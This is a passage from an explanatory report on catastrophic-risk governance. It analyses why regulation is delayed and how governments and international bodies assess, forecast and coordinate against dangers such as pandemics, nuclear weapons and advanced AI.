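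Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, identifies several reasons for the neglect. One is what he calls the unavailability heuristic: people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, and they can't think of one for an unprecedented disaster. Because of "mass numbing", people's concern also fails to keep up with the number of victims, so a million deaths may move them less than one named child. The law is also a poor deterrent, because a large enough disaster could bankrupt whoever caused it or leave no court to hear the case.

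The public often worries more than experts about vivid dangers it has experienced, while experts worry more about rare, global ones. Wiener concludes that the best argument for acting early against these rare dangers is that people cannot learn from experience with them, rather than that they are uncertain. He also warns that precautions can create catastrophic risks. For example, a ban on research into dangerous viruses might delay a vaccine.

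*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) supports the idea that attention is scarce. It draws on interviews with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in the United Nations, the European Commission, the British government and the US Congress, or outside government. One compared legislators to "single parents with three jobs". Another, in late 2019, feared that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after something happened. A third had persuaded a senior congressional aide to change a few words in a directive, and the change moved a significant sum into research on the ethics of catastrophic risk. The member of Congress reportedly neither understood the subject nor cared about it. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but the episode would be hard to explain if organised opposition had been the obstacle.

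When a delay comes from governments' inattention, a crisis can end it. The International Atomic Energy Agency published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents the year before Chernobyl, but governments had no reason to hurry until the accident. Five months later, they adopted a convention on reporting such accidents, and its drafters could draw on the guidelines.

Crises do not always lead to new rules, however. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), the concluding chapter of *Policy Shock*, notes that some disasters change little, possibly including mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy. Some important rules also arrive without a crisis, such as the 1990 American programme against acid rain. *Policy Shock* contains case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, which were chosen because some regulatory change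 had usually followed. The book can therefore show how crises lead to rules, but not how often. The responses it describes ranged from cosmetic gestures that hid inaction to tighter standards and reorganised agencies.

In the conference talk *Recalibrating Risk*, Wiener (2014) listed what makes a crisis more likely to bring change, including surprise, closeness to home and an identifiable victim or villain. He also suggested that an accident may cause more scandal in a safer society. He advised preparing to learn from crises, for instance by keeping a permanent investigation body. This can help with accidents that people survive, including smaller ones that warn of something worse.

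When inattention causes a delay, the subject is missing from plans and budgets, few people oppose a rule, and one determined official or one shocking event can prompt action. Technological risk was almost completely absent from the national disaster reports of 2022 and 2023, which is consistent with this kind of delay.

### Rivalry

A free rider wants others to obey a rule. A rival also worries about what will happen if it obeys and others do not. Even a rule that costs nothing to administer can fail for this reason.

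Suppose two states are deciding whether to develop a dangerous weapon. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both go ahead, each gets 2. If only one goes ahead, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by going ahead whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. Both therefore end up with 2, although both would have preferred 3. Suppose instead that inspectors would catch any state that went ahead, and the penalty would lower its payoff by 2. Going ahead alone is then worth only 2, so each state has good reason to hold back as long as the other does.

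The payoff of 4 for winning the race alone depends partly on what leaders believe. If they think winning would endanger them too, they may value it at less than 3, the payoff when both sides hold back. They would then hold back if they were confident the other side would too, and no penalty for racing would be needed.

The failed negotiations over the Baruch Plan fit this account. Each side wanted the other to move first, and the side that did would have been exposed if the other did not follow through.

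Companies face a similar problem. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees said that a country that regulates alone may encourage businesses to move elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the pace of AI development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that AI developers might discover a danger and release the system anyway. It points to companies in other industries that kept selling products they knew were harmful, which more knowledge would not have prevented.

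Politicians can also exaggerate a race. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes an American debate that treats AI as a winner-takes-all contest for economic and geopolitical supremacy, in which calls for caution can look unpatriotic. This gives a company that dislikes a rule for ordinary commercial reasons a strong incentive to mention China. One way to check whether competition is the real objection is to ask whether the company would accept the same rule if its rivals also had to obey it, under inspection. A company that still refuses has another reason, whereas one that is really worried about its rivals will argue mostly about who moves first and how to catch cheating.

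### Dependence on the companies

Regulators often rely on an industry for information, expertise and future jobs. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation tends to serve the companies it covers, because they care about it much more than anyone else does. For example, a safety rule might cost five companies $1 billion each and be worth $30 to each of 300 million people. The rule would be worth having, since its $9 billion benefit exceeds its $5 billion cost. But no citizen has a reason to spend more than $30 worth of effort supporting it, while each company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on lobbying and still save money if it blocked the rule.

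Carvão and colleagues list the ordinary ways companies can influence regulators without bribery: superior expertise, staff who move between companies and agencies, and the power to decide which questions come up.

Leaded petrol shows how dependence on industry can look like missing knowledge. In 1924 several American workers died of poisoning while making the lead additive, and public health scientists warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison everyone else. Producers suspended sales in 1925. A federal committee found no proof of harm to the public and recommended further studies, and sales resumed in 1926. For about the next four decades, the companies that sold the additive paid for most of the research. Anyone looking at the record in 1950 would have seen a shortage of evidence, which was a result of this funding. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol only in the 1970s and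 banned it for road vehicles in 1996.

AI regulators are in a similar position. Recchia and Belfield observe that most technical expertise on extreme risks is outside government, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks policymakers to set up reporting systems that would require frontier developers to produce evidence for researchers. This request makes sense only if companies already have much of the missing knowledge, or could find it if they were required to look.

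Regulators' dependence on the people they regulate does not always cause delay. The National Institutes of Health relied heavily on biologists to write its rules for recombinant DNA, and still produced them quickly. Stigler worried that industries often seek regulation, because it can keep out competitors. A regulator may also have good reasons to agree with a company. Dependence is a more likely cause of delay when an agency cannot check what companies tell it, or when a draft is weakened just where companies objected and nobody has produced new evidence.

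### Procedure

A veto point is a stage where someone can stop a proposal that others support. A bill in the US Congress normally has to get through committees in both chambers, win 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and be signed by the president. International bodies that work by consensus give every member a veto.

Consensus quickly becomes harder to reach as a group grows. Suppose each of the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had a 1% chance of objecting to a text, independently of the rest. The chance of no objections would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. Under a two-thirds rule, 43 members would have to object to block the text, which would practically never happen. Real objections are not independent, and some states are much more likely to object than others, but the comparison shows how much the voting rule matters even when almost everyone agrees.

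In 1996, the same convention's consensus rule prevented a ban on anti-personnel landmines. That October, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate outside the convention, and they signed a ban 14 months later. Dropping the consensus rule therefore removed most of the delay, but it did not persuade the largest military powers, the United States, Russia and China, to join.

Procedure is often a symptom as well as a cause, because states choose it. A UN official told Nathan and Hyams how tenaciously member states hold on to the power to grant mandates and money. Governments that want to keep control of a subject have good reason to send it to a forum where they can block the result. An observer should suspect procedure when a large majority has accepted a text and a few identifiable members are blocking it, and should then ask why they object.

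### Testing one explanation against another

In *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012) argue that catastrophic risks with different structures need different remedies. Delays in governing these risks also need different remedies, depending on their causes.

| Cause of the delay | Remedy that fits | Where that remedy would be wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Research, testing, incident reports | The parties already accept the danger |
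| Weak incentives | Shared costs, publicity for prevention, funding that outlasts an election | A state would refuse the rule even if it were free |
| Inattention | A responsible official, draft rules ready for a crisis | Opponents are already organised |
| Rivalry | Inspections, steps that all sides take together | No competitor would gain from the restraint |
| Dependence | Independent experts, legal access to company data | The companies do not know the answer either |
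| Procedure | Majority voting, a treaty among willing states | The states that stay out hold the technology |

Comparing cases can help rule out causes of delay. Biologists in 1974 did not know whether recombinant DNA was dangerous, yet rules arrived within two years. After August 1945 nobody doubted what a nuclear bomb could do, but the first international inspection took another 17 years. Missing knowledge is therefore probably a weaker cause of delay than the popularity of the Collingridge dilemma suggests, although two famous technologies are not enough to settle the question.

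American disaster spending rules out some other explanations. Floods and hurricanes are familiar, no foreign competitor gains when a county builds a levee, and the country keeps nearly all of the benefit. The federal government still spent about 15 times as much on relief as on preparedness. That leaves domestic causes, such as what voters notice and what officials think voters want. A government with this problem would probably underspend on global dangers even if every other country paid its share. If a global measure also returned $15 per dollar, a country that received 5% of the benefit would have a second reason to underspend, because it would need a twentyfold return to break even.

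For autonomous weapons, the evidence suggests that rivalry between states causes the delay and that procedure makes it worse. After years of expert meetings, diplomats in Geneva were still arguing over the wording of a mandate, not over facts about the weapons. Another technical study would be unlikely to change Russia's position. A majority vote could produce a treaty, but the states most likely to build the weapons might not join it.

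The delay in regulating advanced AI is harder to diagnose because its causes reinforce one another. Researchers lack evidence partly because developers withhold it, and developers withhold it partly because they compete. A duty to disclose test results could provide some of the missing evidence, but it would not stop a company from releasing a system it knows is dangerous if it expects a competitor to release a similar one next month. When causes overlap like this, it helps to imagine each one solved in turn and ask whether the rule would then be adopted. If better evidence would not change any important player's position, a lack of evidence is not causing the delay.

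Reformers may choose a remedy they can deliver over one that addresses the cause of the delay. The people Nathan and Hyams interviewed saw ways to improve policy through individual effort, better language and institutional reform, but they identified no remedy for economic and strategic competition.

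## Checking whether a government can see a danger coming

Governments that lack knowledge about a danger, or have never thought about it, often set up an office to look ahead. Its work may include scanning for dangers that are not yet on anybody's list, technical assessment of what a known danger could do and how, and forecasting how likely that danger is and when it might come. This work protects people only if an official is required to act on the results and has the money and authority to do so.

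When a new respiratory virus emerges, a doctor might notice an odd cluster of pneumonia cases and report it. A laboratory might then find that people can pass the virus on before they feel ill, and modellers might estimate a 30% chance that it reaches the country within two months. Somebody then has to order masks and tests, but many governments have not given that job to anyone in particular.

If officials rarely act on warnings, most foresight work is wasted. Suppose scanning, assessment and forecasting each work 80% of the time, independently, but officials act on only 20% of the warnings they receive. The country would then respond in time to about 10% of dangers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). Perfect foresight would raise that only to 20%, whereas acting on 80% of warnings would raise it to 41%. Even so, governments have mostly built institutions that study dangers without being required to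 respond to them.

### The office that Congress closed

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, mainly because its members wanted technical advice from outside the executive branch (Kunkle 1995, *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*). Congressional committees asked for studies, and a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans decided which to approve. Staff then worked with outside panels of scientists, companies and interest groups. Finished reports went to Congress and the public at the same time, so a committee chairman could not suppress an unwelcome one (*Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, The Scientist).

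The office was good at technical assessment. In 1993 it estimated that an aircraft spreading 100 kilograms of anthrax spores over Washington on a calm, clear night could kill between one and three million people. It did less scanning, because it mostly studied what committees asked about, and a full study could take two years. It usually set out several options instead of recommending one, and Congress could ignore them all. According to a commentary in The Scientist, its reports only "occasionally" had a clear, identifiable effect.

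In the 1994 elections, Republicans won the House of Representatives for the first time in 40 years and wanted to show voters that they would cut waste, starting with Congress. Republicans presented the Office of Technology Assessment as a duplicate of other agencies, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die*. Closing it in September 1995 saved $22 million a year and eliminated 200 jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). Kunkle notes that members of Congress had worried about duplication when they first discussed the office.

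The argument that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) duplicated other agencies' work looks weak for long technical studies. If it were right, closing the office should have made little difference. Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counts only 16 technology assessments by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, between 2002 and 2019, less than one a year, after several years with none. The OTA produced nearly 750 publications in about two decades, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Office of Technology Assessment*. That total includes background papers, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the loss. Congress could also turn to the National Academies and its own research service.

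In 2019 the Government Accountability Office set up a new science office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. According to a Congressional Research Service report, a study ordered by Congress recommended building up existing agencies but did not evaluate reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could restart the agency by funding it.

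### A law that requires an assessment

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the US Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The department gave the work to RAND, a research organisation, where Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) helped write it. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes the Act's definition of existential risk, which covers only human extinction, so a permanent collapse that left survivors would count as catastrophic rather than existential.

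RAND examined AI, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. It concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, because of the dangers that depend on human activity. The chance of a supervolcano or a large impact stays roughly constant. Scientists can also estimate these natural risks from craters and layers of ash, whereas RAND had to rely much more on judgement for AI.

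The Act goes further than the OTA's founding law because it also requires officials to add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to federal emergency plans and to test it in an exercise. But the first assessment, due within a year, came about ten months late, and the next is not due for a decade. An assessment of AI can be out of date within a year, though a ten-year gap may be fine for volcanoes. In March 2025 President Trump ordered state and local governments to take on more responsibility for disaster preparation. This could work for floods, but it makes less sense for a danger that would hit every state at once.

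The 2024 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem* called the Act a blueprint for risk assessment but argued that no government was making a systematic effort to understand these risks.

### Britain's list of risks

Every two years, British government departments look for risks in their own fields and write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each. Each scenario is a judgement that falls somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. Cabinet Office officials challenge the scenarios, and scientific advisers and ministers approve them. The result is the confidential National Security Risk Assessment, which listed about 130 risks in 2019. The National Risk Register is its public version.

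In a House of Lords (2023) debate, a speaker recalled an official saying that other governments regarded Britain's risk register as the gold standard. Yet the 2017 register expected a new infectious disease other than flu to kill up to 100 people in Britain. By the time of the debate, COVID-19 had killed about 211,000. Officials had rightly ranked a pandemic among the most serious dangers to the country for a decade, but they had flu in mind, for which their worst case was 750,000 deaths, and they badly underestimated the threat from a disease like COVID-19.

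The House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) called the UK government's risk system deficient and too inflexible. It criticised the government's secrecy and a bias against risks that are unlikely but very damaging. It also found that the government's risk assessment dealt badly with dangers that build slowly or set off others. Martin Rees, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sat on the committee that produced the report.

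Part of the bias comes from the time horizon. The assessment scored each risk by its chance of happening within two years. A disaster with a 1 in 500 chance each year has only a 0.4% chance of happening in two years, but over the 30 years that RAND considered, the chance is 1 − (499/500)^30, or about 6%. Each extra point for likelihood on the British scale means a tenfold increase, so the longer horizon alone would raise this disaster's likelihood score by more than a point. The damage scale also stops at five, so an event that killed nearly everyone would score no higher than one that only just reached the top level.

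The committee also found that the Cabinet Office unit in charge of the list could not formally audit departments' plans. Each minister was responsible for the risks assigned to their department, but nobody outside the department had the power to check its preparations.

In its reply, the UK government broadly agreed with the report, accepted many recommendations and promised to consider others. It later extended the horizon to five years for accidents and natural hazards, but not for deliberate attacks. The 1-in-500 disaster has about a 1% chance of happening over five years, which a busy minister can still easily put aside. The government also began to treat AI as a long-running risk, tracked separately from sudden emergencies.

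### Finland's committee and the UN's survey

Finland's parliament created a Committee for the Future in 1993, during a deep recession, and made it permanent in 2000. Once in each electoral term, the government must send parliament a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee's 17 members of parliament draft the reply. The committee also commissions studies of new technologies. This gives elected politicians a reason to spend time on distant problems and obliges ministers to discuss them. But the committee rarely handles bills and does not control a budget, so it cannot oblige ministers to act.

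Finland had masks in stock when COVID-19 arrived because its National Emergency Supply Agency has a legal duty to keep supplies for a crisis. The government opened those stocks in March 2020. A committee that thinks broadly about the future probably helps a government spot coming dangers, but it doesn't replace an agency with a narrow legal duty to store supplies.

For its *Global Risk Report* (2024), the United Nations asked people how well prepared multilateral institutions were for 28 risks. It compiled the list from more than 40 earlier risk reports and ran the survey online between February and May 2024. It received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111; most of the discarded ones were incomplete. Nearly half of the respondents were from Europe and North America, and 83 answered officially for UN member states. Each person rated the institutions on five randomly assigned risks, so about 200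 people at most judged any one risk. The scale ran from 1 ("not at all" able) to 7 ("very able").

| Risk | Identifying it | Reducing its likelihood | Limiting the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 28 risks | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Climate change inaction | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Biorisks | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| New pandemic | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| AI and frontier technology | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
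| Space-based event | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Respondents thought international institutions were better at spotting dangers than at preventing them, but gave them fairly low marks even for spotting AI risks and new pandemics. These scores are opinions, and most sit close to the middle of the scale, where people tend to answer when they are unsure. Respondents ranked AI only 17th of the 28 risks in importance, yet 42% expected it to do significant harm to a large part of humanity within one to seven years, the highest share for any risk.

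The UN promised procedures for responding to complex global shocks by December 2025 and a second survey by December 2026. Governments have also created a UN scientific panel on AI, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed a regular review of relevant science.

### Governments that test AI themselves

A government that cannot examine an AI model has to rely on what the developer says the model can do. Britain and the United States each created an office in 2023 to test models themselves. The American office has since changed its name twice, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

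| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million, before an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A small team with no permanent director |
| Access to models before release | Yes, by agreement with companies | Some, under a voluntary framework |
| Legal power to demand access | None | None |
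| Publication | Publishes much of its research | Has stopped publishing its model assessments |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute itself and from AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The main source for the American centre is the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November 2026, which puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's.

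The American centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In August, members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped publishing its findings. That same month, the White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models, but it had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

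In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which houses the centre. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Being close to the president makes it more likely that someone will act on a finding, but also makes it easier to suppress one. Publishing the results would reduce the risk of suppression, as it did for the OTA. In June a House committee passed a bill that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

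The British institute shows what better-funded technical staff can do. In November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. The directors thought, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

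The warning reached the head of government, and he took it seriously. Burnham had the letter published on 30 November and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he also wants the G20 countries to agree on a compact in 2027. But he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations, without requiring them to accept. The people who could cause the harm had not yet changed what they do. A company could refuse to give the institute its next model, and the institute would have no legal power to compel it.

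### How far to trust the forecasts

A superforecaster is someone who has done exceptionally well in forecasting competitions, usually on questions about politics and economics that resolve within about a year. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. Because nobody could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, the organisers based rewards for long-range forecasts partly on how well people predicted the views of others.

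| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Self-selection may again explain part of the difference, since about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But superforecasters rely heavily on how often similar events have happened before, which helps little with an event that has never happened.

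By 2025, enough of the shorter-range questions had been resolved for the institute to check the forecasts. It found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the experts and the superforecasters. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard that July. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

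Forecasts in a later survey by the same institute, on AI and biological weapons, were wrong in a similar way. Most of the experts thought AI would not match a team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. An OpenAI model had done so by April 2025, a couple of months after the survey closed.

These misses are a good reason to distrust forecasts that dangerous AI capabilities are far away. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, since someone can expect AI to improve quickly and still think that people will keep control of it. In the 2022 tournament, participants who did better on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about the long-range risks. No one can check whether 0.38% or 3% was the better estimate, because the event probably won't happen under either one.

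For many decisions, the disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts does not matter. At the same $10 million per life, the deaths of all roughly 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $3.4 quadrillion. A programme that removed one-hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI would be worth about $130 billion to Americans by the superforecasters' estimate and $1 trillion by the experts', before any discount for events decades away. A government that believed either group should be willing to spend $10 billion on such a programme. The disagreement would matter for a measure that cost $500 billion, such as a long halt to a profitable technology.

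### The country that ranked first

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain second with 77.9. The average was 40.2. COVID-19 appeared two months later and has since killed more than a million Americans.

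Critics soon tested the index against the pandemic. Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that it did not predict how well wealthy countries responded. Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores had more recorded cases and deaths. Preparing for a pandemic may still have helped, because countries with high scores also tend to have older populations and better records, which could help explain the higher counts.

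Suppose the virus kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else, and that it infects the same share of people of every age. About 1.08% of infected people die in a country where 20% of people are over 65, compared with about 0.25% in a country where only 3% are. The older country's death rate is more than four times as high, although both handled the outbreak equally well. If the younger country also records only one death in three, the older country's death rate appears about thirteen times as high.

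Ledesma and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both problems by comparing each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, with what its age structure would predict. After they also adjusted for income, countries with higher scores had lower mortality. But the result did not hold when they used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, so this defence of the index depends on the method used to estimate unrecorded deaths. Jennifer Nuzzo, who co-wrote the study, had also helped lead the work on the index.

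The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), however, compared 177 countries, also allowing for age and under-reporting, and found no meaningful link between the index and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections. At most, the evidence suggests that the capacities in the index may have helped, but not enough to make a country's rank a reliable guide to its performance.

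Even in the favourable study, the United States did much worse than its score implied. The index mostly measured what a country had, such as laboratories and written plans, and could not measure whether leaders would use them. It did include some warning signs about the United States, which ranked first overall but 175th for access to healthcare, and scored poorly on public confidence in government.

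The United States and Britain, the two top-ranked countries, had both rehearsed for an outbreak. During 2019 the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which an imaginary flu from China killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report that October described too little money and confusion over which agency was in charge. British officials rehearsed for an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, in February 2016. A larger exercise that October, Cygnus, simulated a flu outbreak and produced 22 recommendations. The government had completed eight of them by June 2020, and had moved some of the people responsible to planning for a disorderly exit from the European Union.

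South Korea shows that a warning can lead to action. After a MERS outbreak killed 38 people in 2015, the country changed its law so that regulators could approve new diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency. They approved the first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, when the country had fewer than 20 known cases. But South Korea had learned from an earlier outbreak, so its response is weaker evidence that governments will act on a danger they have never faced.

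An official who must act on warnings will sometimes act on a false alarm. In 1976, after a new swine flu infected soldiers at an American army base and killed one of them, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, but about 450 of those vaccinated developed a paralysing nerve disorder and around 30 died. The decision was defensible given what people knew at the time. The 1918 flu had killed about 675,000 Americans, so even a 1% chance of a repeat meant an expected 6,750 deaths, and a vaccine that prevented half of them would have saved over 3,000 people. The next administration nevertheless dismissed David Sencer, the head of the disease control agency, who had recommended the programme. If the government had agreed in advance on the level of risk that would start a vaccination campaign, he would at least have been following a rule.

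## Judging a network of overlapping international bodies

Even a well-prepared government relies on international bodies, usually several at once, to deal with dangers that cross borders. South Korea, for example, quickly approved a COVID-19 test but had no say in how another country handled the start of the outbreak.

### How overlapping institutions behave

Political scientists used to study one treaty or organisation at a time. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, Raustiala and Victor (2004) argued that institutions had come to overlap too much for this and introduced the idea of a regime complex. Their example was the genetic material in seeds and wild plants. For most of history, anyone could take seeds and breed from them. During the twentieth century, governments turned this material into property because biotechnology had made it more valuable. Seed and drug companies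 wanted patents on what they developed, and countries rich in wild plants wanted a share of the profits.

Governments never negotiated this change as a whole. They dealt with parts of it through a 1961 convention on plant breeders' rights, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a network of crop research centres, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the 1992 biodiversity convention. The results were sometimes inconsistent. In 1983 members of the Food and Agriculture Organization still treated plant genes as the common heritage of mankind, but the 1992 convention recognised each state's rights over its own plant genes.

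Raustiala and Victor expected regime complexes to develop differently from single institutions. Rules already in force limit what negotiators can agree next. Governments take an issue to whichever body suits them, which is called forum shopping. Rules also conflict where institutions overlap, because nobody negotiates them all together. To avoid open contradictions, diplomats often agree on vague wording and leave countries to work out its meaning in practice. That may be tolerable for seed patents, where a wrong interpretation costs somebody money. It is riskier for a weapons programme, because two states may discover that they read the rule differently only after one of them has built the weapon.

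Later researchers looked for ways to compare regime complexes. In *The global governance complexity cube*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Westerwinter (2021) compare them by scale (roughly the number of institutions), diversity (how much the institutions differ in kind) and density (how closely their mandates and memberships overlap). *Hybrid institutional complexes in global governance* puts the most weight on diversity, because private and public-private bodies now govern many issues alongside treaties between states.

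Hierarchy also matters. Raustiala and Victor reserved the term "regime complex" for institutions with no agreed ranking, but some networks do have a body at the top. The Financial Stability Board sits above more than 20 bodies that set standards for international finance, and the United Nations has a similar position over 13 regional organisations in peacekeeping. About 80 core institutions deal with climate change, but none can settle a dispute between the others.

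The number of bodies in a network is a poor guide to its reliability unless we also know whether they do the same job. Suppose five bodies each have an independent 20% chance of failing in a crisis. If any one of them could handle the crisis alone, the response fails only if all five do, a chance of 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. If each performs a different essential task, the response fails if any of them does, a chance of 1 - 0.8^5, or about 67%. In practice their failures are not independent, because the same few governments fund most of them and can block several at once.

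### One central body or many

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, and the United States blocked it at the G7. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of other international institutions to ask whether AI needed one central organisation.

Much of that history counts against fragmentation. Developing countries wanted the UN's trade and development conference to handle intellectual property. Richer states moved the subject first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, despite developing countries' protests. The United States has led most of the successful forum shopping, which suggests that having many forums mainly helps states that are already powerful. A dissatisfied state can also found a new institution to compete with existing ones, which political scientists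 call competitive regime creation. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) applies this idea to a new AI body that China has promoted.

Separate institutions can also undo one another's work. After 1987, governments carrying out the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch from ozone-damaging chemicals to hydrofluorocarbons. These spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so one environmental treaty was adding to a problem that another was meant to solve. Governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016. Fragmentation is also expensive. Each secretariat hires its own experts, and poorer countries and campaign groups cannot afford to attend every meeting. Some subjects are also outside every body's mandate. Cihon and colleagues found that international law did not clearly cover cyberwarfare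 using AI, despite the many bodies working on AI.

The main argument for smaller forums is that they reach agreement faster. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. A later round of talks that began in 1986 with 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. That is 3.3 percentage points a month for the small group and 0.4 for the large one. The comparison exaggerates the effect of size, because the later talks also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO. But large climate negotiations have also been slow. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force.

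A central institution can also fail in ways that are hard to repair. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its own procedures in the 1990s. A single powerful body is an obvious target for lobbying, although a large company or state can also afford to send lobbyists to twenty small ones. An ineffective central body may stop governments from trying anything better. Cihon and colleagues consider a badly designed central body worse than fragmentation.

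Separate forums let some countries make progress when others refuse, as happened with the treaty banning landmines. A central body has to choose between strict rules, which keep important states out, and weak rules that everyone can accept. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change included few legal obligations, largely so that an American president could join without a vote in the Senate. The United States has since left twice, most recently on 27 January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*. The other members still have the weaker agreement, even though it did not keep the United States in.

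The political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor made the best-known case for a loose network in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They argued that countries' interests in climate policy differed too much for a single comprehensive treaty. With several institutions, governments could act on one gas or one industry without waiting for agreement on the rest, and could change course as they learned what worked. They did not think every network would do well, so they proposed judging each one by its coherence, accountability, clarity, durability, use of knowledge and fairness.

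The climate record since then only partly supports their argument. Governments did reach separate agreements on aviation, shipping and refrigerants, but the aviation scheme was voluntary at first, the first shipping strategy was not binding, and global emissions are higher than in 2011. No one knows whether a single treaty would have done better. The Kyoto Protocol, the closest thing to one, set no emission limits for developing countries, and the United States never ratified it.

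Climate change also suits partial cooperation unusually well, because if countries responsible for half of all emissions cut theirs, everyone faces less warming. With an engineered pathogen, one careless laboratory could cause a catastrophe even if all the others were careful. An agreement among willing states would reduce that danger but may leave the worst part of it in place. Fragmentation is therefore harder to defend when a single holdout could cause the disaster, although a universal treaty is also hardest to get when one state can block it.

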